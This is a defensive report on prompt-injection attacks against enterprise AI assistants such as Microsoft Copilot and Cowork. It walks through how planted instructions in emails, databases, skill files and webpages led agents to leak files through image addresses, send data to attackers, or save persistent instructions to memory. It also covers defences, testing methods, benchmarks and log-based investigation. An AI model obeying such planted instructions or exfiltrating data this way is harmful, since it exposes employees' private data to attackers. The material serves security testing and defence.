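In the demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the database, which contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. A coordinating agent had the data summarised without reading it, as CaMeL requires, and put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated that request as coming from its user, so it trusted the planted instruction and sent two messages, one to Julie and one to the attacker.

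Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that in any such system, if a tool returns untrusted data and the agents can chain their tools freely, some user request will lead one agent to pass that data to another as an instruction. Chang and colleagues suspected a similar weakness in the multi-agent version of their Enron experiment.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction derived from a tool's output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model and design.

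| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defense, so the benchmark can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds to the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean the model is immune, because people who adapt their attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested.

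The loss of usefulness seems to be shrinking as models improve. On a separate set of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. These experiments used no policies on data, so a company that added its own would probably see a larger drop.

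### What builders can use now

Microsoft has started to add FIDES to its developer tools. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, the toolkit replaces untrusted text with a reference and uses a quarantined model for any reading of it. GitHub's command-line assistant also has experimental support for FIDES. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to selected Work IQ tools, which give agents access to a company's mail and chats. These releases don't establish that Microsoft 365 Copilot itself enforces such labels, so customers should ask whether it does.

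Anyone who uses the toolkit should first check how it handles unlabelled tool output, which it treats as trusted and public by default. A mailbox tool without a label would therefore give a stranger's email the same standing as the employee's own request. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled output should count as untrusted instead.

Researchers are also extending CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds formal checks on a plan before it runs, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the split between two models to assistants that operate a computer directly. This adaptation leaves out CaMeL's data policies and instead limits how the system may call the quarantined model. According to the paper, separating the models doesn't by itself stop an attacker from manipulating the data that passes between them.

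### Never combining all three

A builder who can't track labels through every tool can use a cruder rule that no assistant should have untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out at the same time. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three prevents theft of the private data.

| What the builder removes | What the assistant can still do | What the employee loses |
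|---|---|---|
| Outside email | Find internal documents and send them to people she names | Answers about suppliers' and customers' messages |
| Private data | Sort and acknowledge public enquiries | Replies that need a customer's order or account |
| Outbound channels | Summarise all her mail and files on the screen | Sending, browsing and anything else that contacts outsiders |

Removing the outbound channels is probably the best of these for most employees. They mainly want the assistant to find and summarise things, and they can send the results themselves.

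The rule is easy to break by accident. An agent with no access to the mailbox may still read a stranger's text in a summary that another assistant saved as a Word file. The rule also covers only data theft. An assistant that can't send data out could still follow instructions in an email to delete messages or change a supplier's record, so those actions need a separate limit.

Microsoft applies the same rule to each context instead of to the whole assistant. An agent that has read only public material, or only private material from trusted sources, can work without interruption. The restriction starts when it has read both private data and untrusted text. This keeps the assistant more useful, but requires accurate labels on what it reads.

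### Links and images: checking the answer before anyone sees it

Whichever rule a builder chooses, the software has to account for every way data can leave. Links and images are easy to overlook because the assistant doesn't call a tool to produce them.

SearchLeak, the attack that needed one click on a link, shows when the check has to happen. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot's enterprise search took a query from the link's address and ran it as a prompt. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included the subject line of one of her emails. Subject lines often include login codes.

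Microsoft had a safeguard against this. After Copilot finished an answer, software wrapped it so that the browser would show any image code as plain text. But Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, so the browser requested the image and sent out the data before the safeguard ran.

Varonis concludes that software must sanitise the output at the moment of display. In practice, the software has to check each piece of the answer before it reaches the browser, and should hold back an unfinished link or image until it can check all of it. A stricter design would show everything the model writes as plain text and let the software add the source links from its own record of which documents it retrieved. The model then couldn't write an address that the browser would follow.

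Lists of approved websites need the same care. Bing, for example, fetched web addresses on request, and Varonis advises treating every approved site that does this as a possible route for leaking data.

SearchLeak also undermines FIDES's assumption that the user's message can be trusted, because the attacker wrote that message. A policy that allows data to leave whenever the request comes from a trusted context would have allowed this request. Software should therefore label a prompt that arrives in a link as untrusted, and run it only after the user has read it and pressed Enter.

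### Copilot Cowork: a message to yourself

A message that goes only to the employee can also leak data. Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft 365 agent that carries out longer tasks with the employee's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Cowork asks before it sends an email or posts in Teams. In practice, it didn't ask when the employee was the only recipient, and she had no setting to change this.

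The exemption can leak data, even though the user is already allowed to read everything in a message sent to her. PromptArmor planted an instruction that made Cowork collect download links for her recent files and put them into the addresses of images in a Teams message to her. Anyone with one of these links could download the file without signing in. When she opened the message, Teams loaded the images, which sent the links to the attacker.

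The attack worked in all five trials, and also when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, then a leading model. The instruction took up five lines of an 81-line skill file, a set of reusable directions that the employee had uploaded. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, says the attack doesn't depend on where the instruction comes from, but its five trials used the skill file. An assistant is supposed to follow a skill file, so an instruction in an email might work less often.

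A rule that checks only the recipients would have allowed this message. Costa and colleagues used an additional condition in their AgentDojo experiments that covers this case. In an untrusted context, the software also blocks any message that contains an untrusted link. Teams and Outlook could also block outside images in anything an assistant has written.

Customers have fewer options. An administrator can block downloads from a SharePoint site, which stops the links from working, but employees can then open those files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel. Scheduled tasks need particular attention because the employee isn't there to notice anything odd and the task may repeat every week. Willison (2026) calls preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing agents in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

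### Files, code and sent email

ReLeak used a generated document and a code sandbox to get data out. For documents, a builder can remove outside addresses from any file the assistant creates, or stop background services from visiting those addresses. Doing both would be safest, since a new scanning service could visit the addresses and leak data again even if the assistant hasn't changed.

Code is harder to control because a program can contact the internet in many ways. ReLeak showed why the block on network traffic has to be outside the sandbox, and PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports that an attacker could also get around the network restrictions in Cowork's sandbox.

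Even a short list of permitted destinations can let data out. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack on Anthropic's similar product in which the assistant uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. A filter that checks only the name of the service can't distinguish the customer's account from the attacker's. If the assistant needs the network only occasionally, the builder should keep network access off by default and let an employee turn it on for a particular task.

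Sent email is the most obvious channel and probably the easiest to control, because a single tool does the sending. The tool can require that each recipient's address come from the employee's request or her contacts, and never from retrieved text. Replies need the same check, because a reply to a hostile email goes to the attacker. A rule that lets the assistant answer anyone who has written to the employee therefore gives no protection. Saving the message as a draft is a good default, provided that opening the draft doesn't load images.

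### Asking the user

When a policy blocks an action, the software can refuse it or ask the employee for approval. Asking keeps the assistant useful, but people who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. They argue that information-flow control should get credit for reducing the number of prompts, because many assistants now ask before every action that matters.

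They counted the approvals that different designs would need on AgentDojo. The table shows the results with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025. The first column is the total over all the tasks the assistant completed.

| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ask only when the labels break a policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
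| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the successor to FIDES, tells the planner what the policies are so that it can look for a way to complete the task without needing approval. The gain over FIDES was larger with another model, o4-mini. Approvals fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

Prudentia can also prompt the employee to mark a whole text as trusted instead of approving each action. If a colleague's email lists ten things to do, she approves the email once and the assistant carries out all ten. This saves nine prompts, but a mistake can do more harm. She has to judge the whole email, including anything in it that she can't see on the screen, and one wrong answer lets an attacker's instruction pass as trusted. Approving a whole email seems reasonable if it is short and from a colleague she knows, but risky if it is long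 and from a stranger.

No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would approve every harmless action and stop every hostile one, so the figures measure how often the software interrupts the user but not how well people decide which actions to approve.

An employee can't decide well if the prompt only says "Send this email?" For the customer's price list, she would need to see:

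- the recipient's full address, with a note that it is outside the company
- the exact text and attachments, including any addresses behind links and images
- who would gain access to the list and doesn't have it now
- which message led to the action, and who sent it

The software should take all of this from its own records. If the model writes the explanation, an attacker can influence it to include a reason that may sound convincing, such as "Dana needs this for today's audit." In Copilot Cowork, the employee could open the record of the agent's actions, but it never included the text of the hostile message.

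Current products do only part of this. Microsoft's prototype for Teams lists the people who would newly see a message. Approvals in Agent Framework show the tool and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft describes these approvals as coarse.

The software should refuse some requests without asking the employee to approve them. For example, she has almost no legitimate reason to send part of her mailbox to an unknown server inside an image address. Refusing these requests leaves more of her attention for cases like the price list, where she knows something that the software doesn't.

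### False answers and other remaining risks

If a stranger's email makes the assistant say that parental leave lasts four weeks, no data leaves and no tool runs, so the policies have nothing to block. Costa and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee. They also note that a hostile email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. An employee who asks whether anything urgent came in might then miss a deadline.

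Because the labels record which passages were untrusted, the software can mark the parts of an answer that are based on them and name the sender, even if the model leaves the source out of its citations. An employee who reads "Four weeks, according to an email from outside the company" has a reason to check with HR. A builder could take the stricter approach of blocking every answer based on untrusted text, but then the assistant couldn't summarise outside email at all.

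Marking an answer with its source helps less when the employee expected that answer. If she asks for the printing firm's new bank details and the assistant shows them with the firm's name beside them, the label is accurate even if a criminal sent the details from the firm's hijacked email account. The employee would then make the payment herself, which limits on the assistant can't prevent, so the company still has to confirm the details by phone.

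## Testing the whole system and responding to an attack

The success rate of an attack depends on a company's own mail, settings and employees, so the company can't predict how its assistant would do from a published figure or a vendor's score. To find out, it has to send harmless test messages through the whole system and count how many succeed. It also needs a plan for responding when a real attack succeeds.

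### A test from the inbox to the outbound channel

The test should run in a test tenant, a separate Microsoft 365 or Google environment with no real confidential data. The tester needs written permission from the company and should check the vendor's rules on security testing. The tenant should have the same settings as the real one and a realistic set of documents. If it is almost empty, the assistant's search has little to retrieve besides the planted message, so the measured exposure rate will be too high.

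1. Collect several hundred questions that employees really ask, such as "What is our parental leave policy?" and "What came in this morning?"
2. Have someone who hasn't seen the questions write the test messages, because a real attacker has to guess what people will ask. Some messages should read like ordinary office business, since that wording worked in both EchoLeak and ReLeak.
3. Put a different invented word in each message, so that the tester can recognise its text wherever it turns up.
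4. Add a harmless instruction whose result doesn't appear in the message, such as naming the capital of Peru, so that a summary quoting the message doesn't count as obedience.
5. Send the messages from an outside account, wait for the index to update, and ask each question in a new conversation. Use the same apps as the employees, because a browser and Outlook may treat links and images differently.
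6. Record separately whether the search retrieved the message, whether the model followed the instruction, and whether a request reached a server that the tester controls.

To test whether data can leave through an image or link, some test messages have to ask the assistant for one that points to the tester's server, with an invented word in the address in place of real data. The tester can also ask for the same thing directly, as the user. If the server receives a request for that address, data can leave this way, even if the model followed none of the planted instructions during the test.

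Suppose 1,000 trials give these results:

| Stage | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | 1,000 | |
| Message retrieved | 200 | 20% of questions (exposure rate) |
| Instruction followed | 10 | 5% of retrieved messages (compliance rate) |
| Request reached the tester's server | 5 | 50% of followed instructions |

The success rate per question is

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Multiplying the rates works because each one counts only the cases that passed the previous stage. A tester who measures compliance on one set of messages and exposure on another may get the wrong result, because the messages that a search retrieves most often may also be the most persuasive.

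Recording only the final 0.5% would hide changes in the rates that produce it. If an update halved the compliance rate while a change to the search doubled the exposure rate, the total would stay the same even though the search had become worse. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) observes that existing benchmarks mostly score an attack only as a success or a failure.

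### Tests that skip the search

Many published tests start with the hostile text already in the context. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes the email test in BIPIA, an early benchmark. The system message asks for a summary of an email, and the user message contains the email with an instruction inserted into it. Chang and colleagues point out that other tests guarantee retrieval less directly, for example by putting words the attacker chose into the user's question.

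In the example above, a test of this kind would give a success rate of 2.5%, five times the real one, and would miss any change in the search. But it measures compliance efficiently, because the model reads the planted text in every trial, rather than in only 200 of 1,000 as in the full test. A sensible plan uses both, with thousands of partial trials to measure the compliance rate and a smaller number of full trials to check how the stages work together.

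The position of the injected instruction also matters. BIPIA can insert it at the start, middle or end of the text, but *When Benchmarks Lie* used only the end position for its email tests. A model that had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, as one version of SecAlign did, would do very well on such a test but might still obey an instruction at the top of an email.

### What a clean result leaves open

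Suppose the tester runs 300 independent trials and no attack succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a run of 300 failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. If employees ask 2,000 comparable questions a day, a rate of 1% would mean 20 successful attacks a day. This assumes that a similar hostile message is waiting in the mailbox each time. If an attacker has emailed only one finance director, only her questions expose the assistant to the attack.

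The true rate may be below the upper bound, or even zero. But 300 trials are too few to rule out the 0.5% rate in the example, since a system with that rate would show no successful attacks 22% of the time. Lowering the upper bound to one successful attack in 2,000 questions would take about 6,000 trials with no successful attacks. Ten rewordings of the same question don't count as ten independent trials.

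Repeating the same attacks doesn't test the system against other attacks, and the LLMail-Inject teams often succeeded only after many attempts. So part of the testing should be done by people, or by AI agents like those that helped to find ReLeak, who see the result of each attempt and rewrite the message. The test report should give the number of attempts before the first success. It also helps to withhold some test messages from the team that tunes the defences, because the team may otherwise fit the defences to the test.

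The test also has to include legitimate work, because an assistant that ignores all email would pass every attack trial. Wang and colleagues note that evaluation frameworks for agents came to score the user's task separately from the attacker's goal. The tester should ask the assistant what the insurance broker quoted and have it answer a real request from the finance director. The tester should then count how many tasks it completes, how many harmless messages it withholds and how often it asks for approval. Running these tasks with and without the planted messages also reveals attacks that only make the answer worse.

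### Which benchmarks resemble a mailbox

A company with little time may prefer a ready-made benchmark. Few of them test a search, email and tools together.

*INFUSE* (2026) runs agents through whole tasks and places hostile text in files, metadata, filenames, web pages or emails. *AgentSecBench* (2026) has a retrieval test and a tool test, but its retrieval test delivers a secret through a source that the policy excludes and measures whether the model discloses it. *COPEX* (2026) concerns the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting assistants to tools, and includes instructions hidden in files.

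| Benchmark | Must a search find the hostile text? | Email? | Tools? | Attack success with recent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | No | Yes | No | – |
| AgentDojo | No | Yes, in its office tasks | Yes | 0.0% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 (multi-agent version) |
| LLMail-Inject | Yes, at two of four levels | Yes | Yes, to send email | 2% for GPT-5.2 (500 newly written attacks) |
| *INFUSE* | Unclear | Yes | Yes | – |
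| *AgentSecBench* | No | Unclear | Yes | – |
| *COPEX* | No | No | Yes | 0% to 100%, depending on the model |

LLMail-Inject is the closest match to an email assistant, though its attackers knew the topic of the user's question.

Scores differ so much between benchmarks that a single score is nearly useless for comparing products. GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack but followed the hidden instructions in all 15 runs of *COPEX*'s file-based test. Grok 4.3 and GPT-5 Mini also failed all 15 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed none, but another *COPEX* attack, which tricks the model into misusing a tool, succeeded against both 93.3% of the time.

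Even the perfect scores are weak evidence that the defenses work. If no attack succeeds in 15 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is still about 18%. *COPEX*'s runs are also not fully independent, because they consist of five variants repeated three times.

A public competition has produced a harder set of attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes 2,679 attacks across tool use, coding and computer use, each of which succeeded against at least one model. The organisers keep most of the attack texts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. But they shared the competition data with the participating AI companies for robustness research, so a later model from one of those companies may score well partly because its developers had already seen these attacks.

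### What the logs contain

After a suspected attack, an investigator wants to know which sources the assistant read, which tools it called and which outside addresses anyone contacted as a result. A company that builds its own assistant can log all of this, along with each passage's provenance label, while a Copilot customer depends on Microsoft's audit records.

| What the investigator needs | Where to look | Limits |
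|---|---|---|
| Emails and files that Copilot read | The "AccessedResources" field, which gives an identifier for each item | Has been incomplete in the past |
| Whether Microsoft detected an injection | The "XPIADetected" mark on each item | Misses whatever the detector misses |
| Plugins and web search | The "AISystemPlugin" field | Gives the plugin's name and version, not what it sent |
| The question and the answer | The user's mailbox, through Microsoft's eDiscovery search | Needs special permissions |
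| Outside addresses contacted | No field among the common ones that Microsoft documents | The customer has to ask Microsoft |

Microsoft says its Copilot products create these records automatically if a company has auditing turned on. Auditing is on by default for large organisations but not for small-business licences, Microsoft notes elsewhere, and the records are kept for 180 days unless the customer changes the setting. The customer's network equipment can't fill the gap in the last row, because in ReLeak it was Bing and other Microsoft services that contacted the attacker's server.

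Microsoft's descriptions of the records don't fully agree. The main audit page includes emails among the accessed resources, while Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* mentions only files and documents. A post on Microsoft's security blog lists prompt content as part of the log, but Microsoft's *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) states that audit logs contain neither the prompt nor the response. A tester can settle both points in the test tenant. After a trial in which Copilot clearly used the planted email, the tester checks whether the email's identifier appears in the record.

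The tester should repeat that check after asking Copilot to leave out its sources. In July 2025 a researcher at the security company Pistachio found that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the audit record did not list the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that this could also happen by chance, and that another researcher had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap as affecting files in SharePoint, so it isn't clear whether emails were also missing. The fault is particularly bad for anyone investigating an attack like EchoLeak, in which the attacker's email told Copilot not to mention that email.

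### Finding the affected conversations

The investigator should start from the hostile message, not from Microsoft's detection mark, which may be missing.

1. Find every mailbox that received the message and note its identifier in each, because copies may have different ones.
2. Export the Copilot records for the period. Microsoft explains that filtering by accessed resource has to happen offline, in the exported file.
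3. Keep the records that list the message, and note the "ThreadId", which links a record to its conversation.
4. Retrieve the text of those conversations through eDiscovery. A keyword search can return only part of a conversation, but davidrobbins describes an option that adds Copilot messages from the 12 hours before and after each match.
5. Look in the same records for files that Copilot created or changed, which may contain the attacker's text or an address with stolen data in it.

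Security teams can also search the audit data in Microsoft Defender if they have connected it. For custom agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's audit log gives the transcript's identifier but not its text. A separate Microsoft tool, Data Security Posture Management for AI, tries to fetch the text.

A record that lists the message shows that Copilot read it, but not whether Copilot followed its instructions. Copilot may have followed them even if its answer looks normal. The investigator should treat everything else Copilot read in that conversation as possibly stolen, and change any passwords in that material.

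### Removing the message and its copies

Deleting the email from the inbox may leave the same text in forwards, replies, attachments saved to OneDrive, SharePoint pages, Copilot notebooks and saved answers. Searching for a distinctive phrase finds exact copies, and checking the files listed in the affected conversations may help find reworded ones.

Microsoft's page on the index says that changes to an indexed document take effect immediately, but it gives no time for deletions. After deleting the message, the administrator should therefore repeat the question that brought it up until the message stops appearing. Trying this in the test tenant beforehand shows roughly how long a deleted message keeps appearing.

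Old conversations also need attention, because continuing one can bring the attacker's text back into the context. Microsoft lets an administrator with the right role delete up to ten Copilot items per mailbox at a time. A legal hold or retention policy on the mailbox blocks deletion, so the administrator has to lift it first and restore it afterwards. Permanent deletion can then take about a week. The conversations are also evidence, so the investigator should export them before anyone deletes them, and the company's lawyers should agree before anyone lifts a hold.

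### CoSnitch and the assistant's memory

Some assistants also keep a memory, a store of facts and preferences that they add to the context in later conversations. An instruction saved there can remain after the message that carried it is deleted.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) demonstrated this in August on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer product. CoSnitch combined three flaws. The first made Copilot run an attacker's prompt as soon as the victim clicked a link. The second let the prompt send data from connected services, such as Gmail, to an outside server. The third let hidden text in a webpage make Copilot save an instruction to its memory when the user asked for a summary of the page, and the user still received a normal summary.

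The saved instruction then applied to every later conversation. In one demonstration, it made Copilot tell the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. The standard steps after an account break-in, which are changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device, did not remove the instruction. It stayed until the user deleted it in the memory settings. Varonis knew of no real attacks. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the identifier CVE-2026-24301 and reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers. Such a fix stops new entries, but it doesn't necessarily remove instructions Copilot has already saved.

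CoSnitch involved a different product, so it doesn't show that an email could do the same to Microsoft 365 Copilot. But Microsoft 365 Copilot does have a memory, and *The Devil is in the Context* includes a publicly documented case in which untrusted content changed that memory while the user's task continued normally.

According to davidrobbins, the enterprise version stores each memory as a contact entry in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories that came from it. Legal holds don't preserve memories, so an investigator should copy them before the employee deletes them. An administrator can then find and delete them through eDiscovery or Microsoft Graph, but has to distinguish them from the user's ordinary contacts.

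The test should also cover memory. The tester plants a message with an instruction to remember a harmless, made-up preference, has the assistant summarise the message, and then checks the memory folder and how the assistant behaves in a new conversation the next day.

### When the fault is on the vendor's servers

Customers can't repair Copilot or Gemini. If they learn of a flaw before the vendor fixes it, they can reduce the damage by excluding outside email for the people with the most sensitive data, disconnecting sources, turning off features that send data out, or temporarily withdrawing licences. They usually learn of it after the fix. Cato, for instance, published ReLeak 18 days after Microsoft's last fix.

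The customer's main job is then to search its own logs. The default retention period of 180 days may be too short. A company that began searching when EchoLeak became public on 11 June 2025 could have found records only back to mid-December 2024, a few weeks before Aim reported the flaw. Keeping the records for at least a year seems well worth the cost.

Vendors don't always tell customers that there is anything to look for. Microsoft told Pistachio that it would not assign a CVE to the audit-log fault because the fix was automatic and customers did not need to act, and it had no plans to notify them. Customers had nothing to install, but a hospital or bank that relied on those logs may have needed to reopen an investigation or correct a report to a regulator, which it couldn't do without knowing about the fault.

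A customer should ask for these things before signing or renewing a contract, when it has some bargaining power:

- notice of any fault that could have exposed its data or damaged its logs, with the dates, even if the vendor has already fixed it
- a search of the vendor's server records for signs of the attack in the customer's own environment
- a log of outside addresses that the vendor's services contacted because of the assistant's output
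- the longest time a deleted message can remain in the index, and a way to find and delete planted memories
- results from tests with adaptive attackers, including the number of attempts and the share of legitimate tasks completed
- permission to run its own tests, and a contact who will respond to the findings

The log of outside addresses may be the hardest to get, because it would reveal something about how the vendor's systems work. It is also what a customer most needs after an attack like ReLeak. The customer can tell from its own records that Copilot read the hostile email, but it needs the vendor's records to tell whether the data left.
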